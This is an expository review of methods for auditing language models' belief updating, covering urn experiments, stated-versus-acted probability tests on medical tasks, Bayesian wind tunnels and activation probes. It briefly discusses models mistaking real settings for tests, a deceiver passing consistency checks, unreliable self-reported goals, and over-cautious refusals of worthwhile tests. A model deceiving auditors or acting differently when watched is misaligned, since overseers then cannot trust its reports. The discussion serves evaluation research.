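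Tashfeen Saeed has run this kind of comparison on people and, according to Noor and Yang, found that with the prior and the likelihood ratio held fixed, they updated less on average when the sample was rarer under both hypotheses. Distrust would explain this, but people may also find rare samples harder to judge. For example, if one bag is two-thirds red and the other one-third red, a single red ball and the sequence red, red, blue both have a likelihood ratio of 2, but the sequence is both rarer and more confusing.

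The designs that Saeed registered in 2026 could help separate these explanations. *Decomposing Belief Updating* would assign 800 people to groups that estimate the likelihoods, the final probability, or both, or that are given the correct likelihoods first. If people given the correct likelihoods still got the final probability wrong, they would either be combining the numbers incorrectly or not believing them. A smaller experiment, *Likelihood Magnitudes and Posterior Beliefs*, would keep the likelihood ratio fixed while changing how rare the samples are, and would compare samples of one colour with mixed ones.

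Noor and Yang also cite an experiment by Hu, who compared people's beliefs after signal sequences of different lengths. In this comparison, 95% of the subjects behaved as though they didn't fully trust the set-up they had been given. If that is typical, many of the weights researchers have estimated with Grether's regression partly measure how much subjects trusted the set-up.

### Assuming the rule to find the prior

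An experimenter can also do the reverse, and assume that the subject updates correctly in order to find its prior. In 2024, Zhu and Griffiths did this with GPT-4 in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*. They used a method called *iterated learning*, which psychologists had already tried on people:

1. Show the model some data, such as the results of a few coin tosses, and ask it to estimate the coin's chance of heads.
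2. Have a computer simulate new tosses of a coin with that chance of heads.
3. Show the new tosses to the model in a fresh prompt, ask again, and repeat many times.

Each round loses some of the original data and reintroduces the model's expectations. If the model draws each answer at random from its Bayesian posterior, its answers will eventually follow its prior, whatever data it saw at the start. Zhu and Griffiths found that GPT-4's priors for judging causes, proportions and everyday quantities resembled people's. They then used the method on questions with no data to check against, such as when superhuman AI will arrive.

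The method assumes that the model updates correctly, and the yes-or-no claim shows what happens if it doesn't. The computer starts with "true" or "false" and generates a report that is right 80% of the time. The model reads the report and answers "true" or "false" in proportion to its belief, and the computer uses that answer to generate the next report. If the model updates correctly and its prior for "true" is 20%, then 20% of its answers will be "true" in the long run. If it gives its prior only half the proper weight, a third of its answers will be "true", and the experimenter will conclude that the prior is 33%. If it instead gives each report half the proper weight, the experimenter will conclude that the prior is 18%.

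The match with human priors is somewhat reassuring. But researchers obtained the human priors by making the same assumption, so a flaw in updating that people and GPT-4 share would not show up in the comparison.

An auditor could combine the two approaches by checking a model's updating rule with urn problems and then using that rule to work out the model's priors on open questions. This works only if the model updates the same way on open questions as it does on urn problems.

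### From urns to open questions

At least one result from experiments on people also holds in sports and financial markets. Augenblick and colleagues asked 500 basketball fans for a team's chance of winning before and after a basket. The fans overreacted to baskets in the first quarter, when one basket matters little, and underreacted in the fourth, when it matters a lot. Prices in about 260,000 sporting events and in roughly twenty years of options on the S&P 500 index similarly moved too much when the outcome was far off and too little, or about the right amount, near the end. Nobody knows the correct probabilities in those markets, so Augenblick and colleagues had to compare movement with uncertainty reduction, a test that again depends on assumptions about priors.

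Other experiments suggest that the pattern depends on the details of the task. Bastianello and Imas (2026) argue in *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* that people bring a prior from experience to each new problem and adjust it only for the features they notice. Someone who overlooks one feature will overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones, but someone who overlooks several may overreact to both. A subject's answers can therefore reflect prior experience as well as the numbers the experimenter states, and a language model brings a great deal of prior knowledge to the task.

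Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Yourself*, put a Bayesian task inside a story and found that details with no value as evidence still changed people's beliefs. This is an error in an experiment because the experimenter has defined those details as irrelevant. But writers usually mention things for a reason, so outside an experiment, a reader who takes a stray detail as a hint will often be right.

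Language models may also behave differently because they can recognise an urn question as an exercise, and the sensible way to do an exercise is to accept its numbers. A model that accepts them has shown that it can calculate, but not that it would trust a similar claim in an email or a news report. It may also accept numbers too readily outside exercises, for example when it mistakes a real setting for a test. To get closer to ordinary use, an auditor could replace "this source is right 80% of the time" with a list of the source's past reports and what turned out to be true. The auditor can still roughly calculate the correct answer, and the model can estimate the source's accuracy itself, though it must still believe the list.

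The auditor gives up a lot of control in BayesBench's medical task. Simulated patients described their symptoms over several turns, some exaggerating and some playing them down, and the models judged how urgent each case was. The best models became about 80% confident of the patient's true reporting style. But even when patients described their symptoms accurately, the models classed between 54% and 95% of the "urgent" cases as emergencies.

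Samanta and colleagues could compare these answers with the labels in their dataset, but they had no formula for the correct posterior. The models may have misread the symptoms or overestimated how common emergencies are. Or they may have judged the symptoms correctly but chosen the more cautious label, because sending a patient to hospital unnecessarily is usually a smaller mistake than leaving an emergency at home.

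## When choices mix beliefs with goals

An AI that sends too many patients to hospital may overestimate how ill they are, or it may consider a missed emergency much worse than a wasted trip. This ambiguity arises whenever an auditor sees what an AI does but not what it believes. The auditor then has to account for the AI's goals, meaning how good or bad it considers each possible result, as well as its world model and updating rule.

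### One refusal, many explanations

Suppose a model gives a patient a 30% chance of being ill and declines to order a test. Let G be what a test gains if the patient is ill, and C what it costs if the patient is healthy. Ordering the test is worthwhile if

$$0.3\times G>0.7\times C,\qquad\text{that is, if}\quad \frac{C}{G}<\frac{3}{7}$$

Refusing the test is optimal if a needless test does more than 3/7 as much harm as a needed test does good. An auditor who doesn't know how the model weighs that harm against that benefit can't call the refusal a mistake.

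Usually the auditor doesn't know the 30% either. Say the model started at 20% and then read a report of illness from the source that is right 80% of the time, so that the auditor expects it to believe 50%. If it does, its refusal makes sense only if a needless test costs more than a needed one gains. In general, a model that follows Bayes' rule will order the test if

$$\text{likelihood ratio}\times\text{prior odds}>\frac{C}{G}$$

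Halving the prior odds therefore has the same effect on every choice as doubling the cost ratio. An auditor couldn't tell whether the model rates the illness as rare or ordering tests as costly, even after watching it treat thousands of patients with different symptoms.

Telling the model what is at stake helps separate its beliefs from its goals. Smolin and Wilder described the same stakes to models in three ways: as a probability above which to act (such as 33%), as a rule that a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm, and as a bet at 2:1 odds. A rational agent would make the same choices under all three. For the most capable models, a formula fitted to choices under two of the descriptions in two fields explained roughly 60% to 80% of the variation in choices under the third description in a new field. It did much worse for weaker models. Strong models thus seem to combine a fairly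 stable belief with the stakes they are given, but people seldom state the stakes in ordinary use.

### Why behaviour doesn't reveal its own explanation

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that an observer can learn little from behaviour alone. Their motivating case was an AI that tries to work out what people want by watching them. They divided a person into a *reward function*, which specifies how much the person values each action in each situation, and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's biases and false beliefs.

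Even an observer who knows what a person would do in every possible situation can't recover the person's reward function, because every reward function fits the behaviour under some planner. For example, a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour is compatible with any reward function.

Take a model that orders tests for high-risk patients and for nobody else. At least four accounts fit everything it will ever do:

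- It wants patients to be well at a reasonable cost, and it reasons well.
- It has no goal and just follows the rule.
- Its only goal is to perform exactly these actions, and it always succeeds.
- It wants to harm patients and waste money, and it always picks the worst way of doing so.

Scientists often prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and found that preferring the simplest account doesn't help. Every account has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a program for the behaviour itself. The accounts with no goal, or with the goal of doing exactly what the model does, add almost nothing to that program, so they are among the simplest. The malicious account is the sensible one with two minus signs added, so it is about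 as simple.

They also argue, informally, that a sensible account of a person is probably longer than the trivial ones because it has to include the strength of each bias. In one experiment, for example, irrelevant numbers influenced what people would pay for chocolate more than what they would pay for wine. The whole result depends on a reasonable choice of programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible account is the shortest.

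All four accounts predict the same choices, so the difference matters only when someone acts on one of them. A developer who believes the sensible account might improve the model's planning, which would be disastrous if the malicious account were true.

People still guess each other's aims, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share *normative assumptions* about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that nobody could learn these from observation alone. An auditor who treats a model's stated probability as its belief makes such an assumption, because stating a probability is also behaviour. The auditor can also draw on other evidence, such as the model's instructions and its internal workings.

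### Beliefs about things that matter to the agent

Economists traditionally infer people's beliefs from the bets they accept, which works only if a dollar is worth the same to them whatever turns out to be true. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, gives the example of a woman whose husband is paralysed. She privately thinks he has a 10% chance of recovering. She would also enjoy extra money more if he recovered and they could spend it together. If a dollar is worth φ times as much to her in that case, her bets will reflect distorted odds:

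$$\text{odds implied by her bets}=\varphi\times\text{odds she believes}$$

With φ = 3, her real odds of 1 to 9 become 1 to 3, and she will bet as if she gave him a 25% chance. Economists call preferences like hers *state-dependent*. When the economist Robert Aumann raised this difficulty with Leonard Savage, Savage replied that it was serious, "but I am willing to live with it until something better comes along".

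Tsakas proposes having the woman bet on a doctor's competence instead of her husband's health. She hears that the doctor has predicted a recovery, and that there is a 50% chance the doctor is a charlatan whose predictions are pure noise. She then bets on whether the doctor is a charlatan, once supposing that her husband recovers and once supposing that he doesn't. Within each supposition, his health is fixed and she has no reason to care about the doctor's competence, so her bets reveal her beliefs.

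Suppose these bets imply a 20% chance of a charlatan if he recovers and a 60% chance if he doesn't. The two have to average to 50%, so she must give recovery a 25% chance after hearing the prediction:

$$0.25\times 20\%+0.75\times 60\%=50\%$$

The chance that he recovers and the doctor is a charlatan is then 0.25 × 20% = 5%. Dividing this by the 50% chance that the doctor is a charlatan gives a 10% chance that he recovers if the doctor is one. A charlatan's prediction gives her no information, so 10% was also her estimate of his chance of recovery before she heard it.

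The method replaces an implausible assumption with several milder ones. She must not care about the doctor once her husband's health is settled, she must accept the stated 50%, and she must update by Bayes' rule. Tsakas says the method can accommodate other updating rules if the analyst first measures how the person updates. An auditor using the method to test the updating rule would therefore need to know that rule already.

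A language model's stated probabilities could be distorted in the same way without any bets. For instance, a cautious medical model might exaggerate the odds of illness to make sure someone examines the patient. If it always multiplies the odds by the same factor, the ratio between its odds before and after a report stays the same. The model that went from 20% to 30% multiplied its odds by 1.71, whether or not it exaggerates in this way. Constant exaggeration therefore can't explain any error in the size of that update, but it can make the model's beliefs seem to move too much over time.

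### The equity premium puzzle

Financial economists don't know investors' preferences, so they often ask how extreme those preferences would have to be to explain the data. The best-known case is the *equity premium puzzle*, which the economists Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott described in 1985. From 1889 to 1978, American shares returned about 7% a year after inflation, and safe short-term debt less than 1%. Investors should want a higher return on shares, since shares tend to fall when times are bad. But people's total spending varied so little from year to year that the standard theory couldn't explain such a large premium.

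The theory measures dislike of risk by *relative risk aversion*, which describes how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as a person gets richer. Someone with $100,000 and a relative risk aversion of 10 would pay about $4,400 to avoid an even chance of winning or losing $10,000. Mehra and Prescott treated 10 as the highest plausible value. Even then, their model could produce a premium of at most 0.35 percentage points.

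A high enough aversion to risk would have explained the equity premium, so the data didn't refute the theory. Economists called the premium a puzzle because they found it hard to believe that investors were that averse to risk, and they looked for other explanations, such as fear of rare disasters.

### How much movement can risk aversion excuse?

Augenblick and Lazarus applied the same approach to changes in beliefs. An option's price, like a share's, mixes investors' beliefs with their preferences. By comparing the prices of options on a share index, an economist can calculate implied odds that the market's return will fall in the lower of two ranges rather than the higher. As with the woman's bets, these are the investors' real odds multiplied by φ. Here, φ is the value to investors of a dollar if the market ends in the lower range, divided by its value if the market ends in the higher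 one.

The distortion can make rational beliefs look too volatile. In the earlier example, a person watches two tosses of a fair coin and gives the probability that both will be heads. If a dollar is worth three times as much to this person after two heads than after any other result, a real belief of 25% appears as 50%, and one of 50% appears as 75%. The real beliefs pass the movement test, but the apparent ones start with an uncertainty of 0.25 and move by 0.3125 on average, so someone who updates perfectly seems to move 25% too much.

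Augenblick and Lazarus found a limit to this effect. Let q be the apparent probability at the start and p the real one. Let X₁ be the average excess movement of the apparent beliefs (movement minus initial uncertainty) when the event happens, and X₀ the average when it doesn't. If the event really happened with probability q, the excess would average to zero:

$$q\,X_1+(1-q)\,X_0=0$$

It actually happens with probability p, so the average excess is

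$$p\,X_1+(1-p)\,X_0=(q-p)(X_0-X_1)\le(q-p)\,q$$

The last step holds because X₀ − X₁ can't exceed q, whatever evidence arrives. In the coin example, the limit is 0.125, twice the actual excess of 0.0625. As φ grows, p shrinks towards zero and the limit rises towards q², so if the apparent probability starts at 20%, no value of φ can account for an average excess above 0.04.

An economist can also solve the formula for the smallest φ that would make the observed movement consistent with sound reasoning. In the coin example this gives about 1.7, although the true value was 3, because the limit allows for the most favourable pattern of evidence. The real distortion could therefore be much larger than this minimum.

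### What the option prices showed

Augenblick and Lazarus used options on the S&P 500 index from 1996 to 2018 and divided possible returns into ranges, most of them five percentage points wide. After they corrected for noise in the prices, the apparent beliefs moved 123% more than their initial uncertainty. For seven of the nine pairs of neighbouring ranges, no value of φ could explain the movement, and in four of those, sampling error couldn't explain the result either. For the other two pairs, which were nearest the middle, the smallest values of φ that could explain the movement were 19.4 and 4.8.

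Their overall estimate was 54.7, and they could reject anything below 9.8. At 54.7, investors would value a dollar about 55 times as much in one range as in the next one up. Augenblick and Lazarus translate this into a relative risk aversion of 1,075, though they consider about 20 reasonable. The translation exaggerates because it uses a straight-line approximation that is accurate only when φ is close to 1. If relative risk aversion is constant, 54.7 corresponds to about 82 and the lower limit of 9.8 to about 47, both still far above 20.

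Investors' attitude to risk could also have changed while an option was being traded. If φ could change freely, it could explain any price movement. Prices could swing between 10% and 90%, for example, while beliefs stayed at 50%. But such swings would be predictable, which rational investors shouldn't allow. In simulations where investors gradually learned a final φ somewhere between 1 and 9, average movement rose by only 0.015, from about 0.25. Excess movement in the real data also had no detectable relationship with a measure of fluctuations in risk aversion. Augenblick and Lazarus conclude that investors probably overreact to information, though they leave open that changing attitudes to risk play some part.

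A wrong prior has the same effect as φ, because both multiply the odds by a constant. Augenblick and Lazarus therefore argue that bad priors generally can't explain their results either. This helps an auditor, who can use one number for both the prior and a constant distortion caused by goals. But their argument assumes that investors know how the evidence arises, so a false signal model could still explain the results.

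### The same calculation for a medical model

Suppose a medical model gives many patients a 20% chance of illness, and the auditor follows its stated probabilities until each diagnosis is certain. Movement exceeds the initial uncertainty by 0.03 on average. From the formula,

$$(0.20-p)\times 0.20=0.03,\qquad p=0.05$$

The model would have to be overstating the odds of illness by a factor of at least 4.75, through caution, a wrong prior or both. This explanation implies that at most 5% of these patients turned out to be ill, which the auditor can check.

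In finance, economists can usually assume that a dollar is worth more in bad times, so they know which way φ distorts the odds. An AI, however, might understate the odds of illness rather than exaggerate them. The corresponding formula shows that understating the odds by a factor of 1.25 would be enough to explain its choices if about 24% of the patients are ill. If the true figure is between 5% and 24%, neither exaggeration nor understatement can explain them, and the AI must have a false signal model or a faulty updating rule, unless its distortion of the odds changed along the way.

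### Do models act on the probabilities they state?

An auditor who has a model's stated probabilities and its choices can test whether the two are consistent without knowing the model's goals. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran this test on GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The four tasks were diagnosing heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and of crying in children. For each of 200 cases per task, each model gave the probability of a condition in one chat and, in another, diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or deferred the decision. The researchers repeated this five times.

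The test was whether any agent could hold the stated probabilities and make the same choices as the model. The agent could have any goals and didn't have to choose perfectly. The only restriction was that it had to value actions according to the patient's true condition, not the evidence itself. Without this restriction, any choices could be explained by saying that the model's goal was to do whatever it did when it saw that evidence.

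Any such agent meets two conditions. First, once the auditor knows the stated probability, the agent's choice must not help predict who is ill. Suppose a model gives a group of patients a 30% chance of illness, but half of those it diagnoses as ill have the illness, compared with a fifth of the others. The model must have used information that it left out of the 30%, and no goal can explain that. Second, the choices must shift in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises. If the only options are to diagnose illness or not, a model that diagnoses it more often at 20% than at 40% breaks this condition unless it prefers wrong diagnoses to right ones.

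All sixteen combinations of model and task failed the condition on prediction, but the failures were often small. When Yamin and colleagues trained a separate program to predict illness, giving it the model's choice as well as the model's stated probability clearly improved the predictions in only eight combinations. The condition that choices shift consistently with the stated probability held in nine combinations and was clearly violated in one, Llama's diagnoses of fever. The other six were consistent with this condition but inconclusive.

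A model can fail the prediction condition without hiding anything. If it rounds 27% and 33% to 30%, or reaches slightly different beliefs in the two chats, its choice will carry information that its stated belief doesn't. Passing both conditions wouldn't prove honesty either. Yamin and colleagues proved that a model passes if and only if its choices look like those of some near-rational agent that really holds the stated beliefs, and they note that a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could do this.

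*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that models' choices fit their stated beliefs well in a simpler setting. The models decided whether to accept contracts for tasks they might fail, and mostly accepted when their stated chance of success was above a consistent threshold. The goals that best fitted their choices were also sensible, because they always ranked more profit above less.

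### Working out a model's costs from its choices

A companion study, *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), estimated the goals behind the medical choices. It treated each model's stated probabilities as its beliefs and found the penalties for a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral that best explained its decisions. The table compares these penalties with those the models gave when asked, and adds the prediction result from the earlier study.

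| | Error in predicting illness removed by adding the model's choice | Choices explained by the best-fitting costs | Choices explained by the costs the model stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6% | 82% | 24% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 5% | 75% | 58% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5% | 73% | 41% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15% | 61% | 55% |

The models described their own goals poorly. The best-fitting costs explained the models' choices better, partly because the researchers chose those costs to match the choices. In some tasks, models also deferred almost every time, which a high enough preference for deferring easily explains.

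Giving a model the correct probability can change its apparent goals as well as its beliefs, so it doesn't cleanly separate the two. When models were given the correct probability, their choices became much more consistent, and fitted penalties explained 90% to 99% of them. But the penalties had changed too, as though the models now treated deferring as worse. When Yamin and colleagues assumed that only the beliefs would change, their predictions of how much each model would improve had a weak negative correlation with the actual improvements (−0.26). When they allowed the penalties to change too, the correlation was 0.75.

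So an auditor can't assume that correcting a model's beliefs leaves its goals unchanged. But part of the apparent change in goals may be a change in beliefs. A model might defer to a doctor because it thinks the doctor will examine the patient and do better. A precise probability in the prompt could make the doctor's opinion seem less useful. This would appear in the fitted costs as a change in how much the model dislikes deferring.

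### Reporting the smallest excuse

An auditor who can't isolate one cause can still report how far each assumption would have to change to make the model's behaviour rational. For the patient with a 20% prior and a report of illness from the 80% source, the model declines the test, even though the hospital considers the harm of a needless test to be one fifth of the benefit of a needed one. The table changes one assumption at a time.

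| | Auditor's assumption | Smallest change that excuses the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 20% | 4.8% |
| Accuracy of the source | 80% | 44% |
| Weight on the evidence | 1 | −0.16 |
| Cost of a needless test as a share of the gain from a needed one | 1/5 | 1 |

This rules out two of the usual explanations, distrust of the source and slow updating. At these costs the test was worthwhile even before the report arrived, so neither can explain the refusal unless the model treated a report of illness as a sign of health. It would be doing that if it believed the source was right only 44% of the time, or if it gave the report a negative weight. That leaves a low prior, unusual goals or a combination, such as an 11% prior and a cost of one half. The model might also have chosen carelessly, which the auditor can check by asking again.

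The auditor should also report combinations of changes, because two modest changes may be more believable than one large one. Here, the auditor can divide the required factor of five between the prior and the costs in any way.

Somebody then has to judge which excuses are too extreme, because the calculation can't determine that. Economists have used their own judgement to limit discount rates, as Shiller did, and risk aversion, which Mehra and Prescott capped at 10 and Augenblick and Lazarus accept up to about 20. These limits draw on knowledge of how people behave elsewhere, such as when they buy insurance. Nobody has comparable knowledge of the goals language models normally have, and the models' own descriptions of their goals are unreliable. An auditor can at least publish the whole range of excuses and set the limits before seeing the results, so that nobody can adjust them to reach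 a preferred verdict.

The people who deploy a model are better placed to set limits on its goals than on its beliefs. If the hospital has told the model that a needless test does one fifth as much harm as a needed test does good, a different trade-off would still explain the model's refusal but no longer excuse it. The hospital would count the model's goals as the fault. Models often fail to adopt the trade-off they are given. In the companion study, GPT-5's implied trade-off moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of cases with high reasoning and in 25% with minimal reasoning. The only excuse left in the table is a prior of 4.8% or less, which the hospital can compare with its own records of how many such patients were ill.

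## Evidence from inside the model

A hospital can compare a model's prior with hospital records, but it still sees the model only from outside. The model's developer can rerun the model from the same starting point with one piece of evidence changed, examine the training data that shaped its view of the world, and read the numbers it computes as it runs.

### Reruns with altered evidence

A rerun changes only the evidence, as when Atwell and colleagues swapped a named person's opinion for the user's. Any difference between the two answers beyond the model's random variation therefore comes from that change. Economists who study announcements cannot rerun them, so they average over many companies and hope that other news cancels out.

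The auditor can usefully rerun the model that moved from 20% to 30%, replacing the report with a sentence of similar length that has no bearing on the claim. A model that underweights evidence or distrusts the source should stay at 20%, while the low-prior model should drop to its working prior of 10%. To separate the first two, the auditor can attribute the report to the 95% instrument, which moves the distrustful model much further.

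That doesn't settle the matter, because a model could also have an updating rule that mishandles reports from people but works well on instrument readings. Such a model would give the same answers as the distrustful model in every rerun. Reruns show how a model's answers depend on its evidence in much more detail than a market's history could, but they are still observations of behaviour.

### What the training data asked for

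Language models first learn by predicting the next token in a huge collection of text. Training scores each prediction by the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. As Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, prove, the predictor with the best average score is a Bayesian whose world model matches the training data. In a simplified notation, it gives y, whatever comes next, the probability

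$$q^*(y\mid c)=\sum_\theta P(y\mid\theta)\,P(\theta\mid c)$$

where c is the text so far, θ is the hidden fact that y depends on, and the probabilities are frequencies in the training data. The proof is short. The logarithmic score is best, on average, for a predictor that reports how often y really follows c, and by Bayes' rule that frequency equals the sum on the right.

Suppose a source advertised as 80% accurate judged 1,000 claims in the training data. Of these, 200 are true and the source confirmed 126 of them, while 800 are false and it confirmed 296. The source was therefore right 63% of the time. Of the 422 claims it confirmed, 126 are true, so a model that learned these data perfectly would give a confirmed claim about a 30% chance of being true. An auditor with access to the data could then trace the model's low estimate of the source's accuracy to these examples.

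The theorem describes the target of training with unlimited data and an unlimited network, which a real network may miss. Developers also train commercial models further on other objectives, and nobody can list all the hidden facts behind the trillions of words in their training data. Researchers have therefore built small worlds in which they control all the training data.

### Bayesian wind tunnels

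Agarwal and colleagues call such a world a *Bayesian wind tunnel*, a prediction task with an exactly known posterior and far too many possible cases to memorise. They trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, from scratch on several such tasks.

In one task, every sequence uses a new code, one of about 2.4 quintillion possible, that replaces each of 20 symbols with another. The network is shown some of the replacements and has to predict the next. The correct posterior gives equal probability to every symbol not yet used, so after 15 replacements each of the remaining five has a 20% chance. The network's uncertainty differed from the correct value by an average of 0.003 bits. A network of the same size without the transformer's mechanism for looking back at earlier tokens was off by 1.85 bits.

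In another task, the network tracked a process that moved at random among five hidden states. Its average error was 0.000075 bits on sequences of the training length and 0.029 bits on sequences 2.5 times as long. Renumbering the hidden states made no difference, which suggests that the network had learned a general procedure.

Wind tunnels avoid a weakness of urn experiments, where the subject has to believe the experimenter's description. These networks were trained only on the world they were tested in, so nothing in their training conflicted with it.

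Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026), in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, made the task harder by adding a choice between two kinds of code. Half of the codes were arbitrary, and the other half swapped symbols in pairs, so that if 3 became 9, then 9 became 3. In one example, two ordinary replacements raise the probability of a swapping code from 50% to only 55%, and a single confirmed swap then raises it to 95%. The trained network's implied probability was off by an average of 0.4 percentage points.

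The same network design failed completely when the special codes shifted every symbol by a fixed number of places and the researchers relabelled the symbols in each sequence. A network over a hundred times larger did no better. It couldn't compute whether the evidence fitted a shift, so it had no result to weigh. This failure could count as a faulty signal model or as faulty reasoning, and I see no sharp line between them here.

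Dalal and colleagues also gave the swapping task to commercial models from 2024 and 2025. The average error ranged from 0.18 for GPT-4o to 0.50 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. They caution that the comparison is uneven, since only their own network had trained on the task and they had to estimate the commercial models' probabilities from partial data. The commercial models may also have started from a different prior, because the prompt told them that the code matched 16 numbers one to one, but not that half of such codes were swaps. If every one-to-one code is equally likely, only about one in ten million swaps all its numbers in pairs. A flawless Bayesian with that prior would still consider a swapping code very unlikely after two confirmed swaps, whereas the reference answer is 99.6%. So researchers face the joint hypothesis problem again when they test a model whose training they didn't control.

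### How a probe reads a belief

As a transformer reads, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, its *activations*, and revises the list layer by layer. A *probe* is a simple formula that predicts something of interest from these numbers. To build one, researchers collect activations from many texts for which they know the right value, then use linear regression to find the weights W and the constant k that predict it best:

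$$\text{belief}\approx W\times\text{activations}+k$$

They then test the formula on activations they didn't use to fit it. The usual score, R², is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, used probes to look for an ideal observer's beliefs inside small transformers. Their training data came from processes that move among hidden states and emit a token at each step. If b(i) is the observer's belief that the process is in state i, then after seeing token x the belief in each state j becomes

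$$b'(j)\;\propto\;\sum_i b(i)\,P(x,j\mid i)$$

where the last term is the chance that a process in state i emits x and moves to j. This is Bayes' rule for a hidden state that keeps changing.

One of their illustrations is a process that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit. An observer who has seen only "01" knows that the next digit is the random one, because a random 0 would have been followed by another 0. An observer who has seen only "10" can't tell which of the two digits was random, so the next digit is already fixed but the observer doesn't know whether it is 0 or 1. Both observers give each digit a 50% chance, but the second will learn exactly where the process is from the next digit, while the first already knows and will learn nothing. A probe might reveal this difference, which doesn't show up in the reported probabilities.

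Shai and colleagues found such differences in the activations of a network trained on two random digits followed by a third that depends on whether they differ. An ideal observer of this process can hold 36 distinct beliefs, many of which imply the same prediction for the next digit. Distances between the network's internal representations matched distances between the ideal beliefs (R² = 0.95) much more closely than distances between next-digit predictions (R² = 0.31). In a second network, trained on a process with three hidden states, the ideal beliefs form a fractal inside a triangle. Using a probe, the researchers found nearly the same fractal in the network's 64 activations, and it disappeared when they shuffled which belief went with which text. They did not test whether the network used these beliefs.

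Later work found the same geometry in other types of network. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) covers recurrent networks as well as transformers and describes how a transformer's attention mechanism builds the beliefs from earlier tokens.

### From toy networks to large models

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, applied the method to six openly available language models, the largest with about nine billion parameters. They gave each model sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden-state processes, most of them new, and the models had to work out the process as they read. Once the models' predictions had settled, probes recovered the ideal observer's beliefs with a peak R² of 0.83 to 0.99. For two of the four families of processes, the activations held more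 information about the beliefs than the correct next-letter probabilities did.

Qwen3.5-9B typically predicted the next letter about as well as a simple rule that uses only the last three to five letters. In most cases, a readout that Balcells and colleagues fitted to the activations predicted the next letter better than the model's own output did. Some of the error therefore seems to arise between the belief and the answer, though the readout had the advantage of being fitted to the correct probabilities.

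Balcells and colleagues chose processes that the models predicted well. That makes sense for a first test, but an auditor mostly wants to know what happens inside a model that updates badly.

Ordinary text is harder, because nobody knows the correct posterior. To get text with a known posterior, Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, had a language model write 400,000 short documents while a hidden variable influenced its word choices. The variable had eight values arranged in a ring and occasionally moved to a neighbouring value. Jerpelea could calculate the ideal posterior at every token. In a 110-million-parameter network trained on the documents, a probe recovered this posterior with an R² of 0.49. The probe picked the correct value 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the ideal observer.

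Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched Gemma-2-9B for similar structures in ordinary web text, without planting any. Of 13 candidate groups of internal features, five passed a test of whether their combination predicted the next word better than any single feature. Experiments that altered the activations gave some support to only one of these five, which seemed to track whether a text was in the first, second or third person. This does not show that the method can read a model's belief about a merger or a diagnosis.

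### Does the model use what the probe finds?

If probes could read a model's beliefs about ordinary claims, an auditor could use them to diagnose directly why the model moved from 20% to 30%. The table shows the probe readings we would expect under each explanation, and adds a fourth explanation, that the model reasons well but answers cautiously.

| | Internal belief before the report | Accuracy it attributes to the source | Internal belief after the report | Stated answer |
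|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underweights evidence | 20% | 80% | 30% | 30% |
| Distrusts the source | 20% | 63% | 30% | 30% |
| Low prior | 10% | 80% | 30% | 30% |
| Answers cautiously | 20% | 80% | 50% | 30% |

This diagnosis needs a new maintained assumption that the probe finds what the model uses. Jerpelea's experiment shows how that assumption can fail. A second network was trained on documents in which the hidden variable jumped to any of the other seven values, so it had no ring to learn. A probe on that network still recovered the ring-based posterior with an R² of 0.41. Most of the first network's score of 0.49 therefore reflected clues in the recent words, which any network could pick up, and only the remaining 0.08 seems to come from having learned how the variable moved. The average activations for the eight values gave better evidence. They fitted the true ring better than any of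 the other 2,519 possible orderings in the first network, but not in the second.

A high score can also hide the error an auditor is looking for. Suppose a network's internal beliefs always move half as far from 50% as they should, reaching 65% when the right answer is 80%. The regression will double the distance, and the probe will score a perfect 1. A low score isn't conclusive either. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the two-random-digits task perfectly without storing the beliefs in a form a linear probe can read.

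For everyday claims, it isn't clear what to fit the probe to. The experiments above used an ideal observer's posterior, which nobody can calculate for a rumoured merger. A probe fitted to outcomes might find information that the model has but doesn't believe. One fitted to the model's own answers will learn to predict them, so the cautious model in the table will look like the one that underweights evidence.

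Researchers can check whether a model uses a belief by changing it. Balcells and colleagues replaced the activations at the last ten letters with those for a different belief, such as the one the model would have held if those letters had been different. This is like rerunning the model with altered evidence, but without changing the text. When they did this in the later layers, the models' predictions matched the new belief about as well as their normal predictions matched the original one. Inserting random beliefs had no such effect. But every belief includes a forecast of the next letter, and that part alone could have produced the result. It is still unknown whether the rest of the belief influences later predictions.

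Changing one belief can also disturb others. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found that a model's beliefs about the average and spread of a set of numbers lie on curved surfaces, so moving the activations in a straight line tended to shift both beliefs when the researchers meant to change only one. The problem may be milder for unrelated beliefs. Jerpelea cites *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) for the finding that networks store beliefs about separate hidden variables in nearly independent directions. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) reports that a network represented two interacting agents' beliefs separately and relied on those representations for its predictions.

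### A world model recovered from competent behaviour

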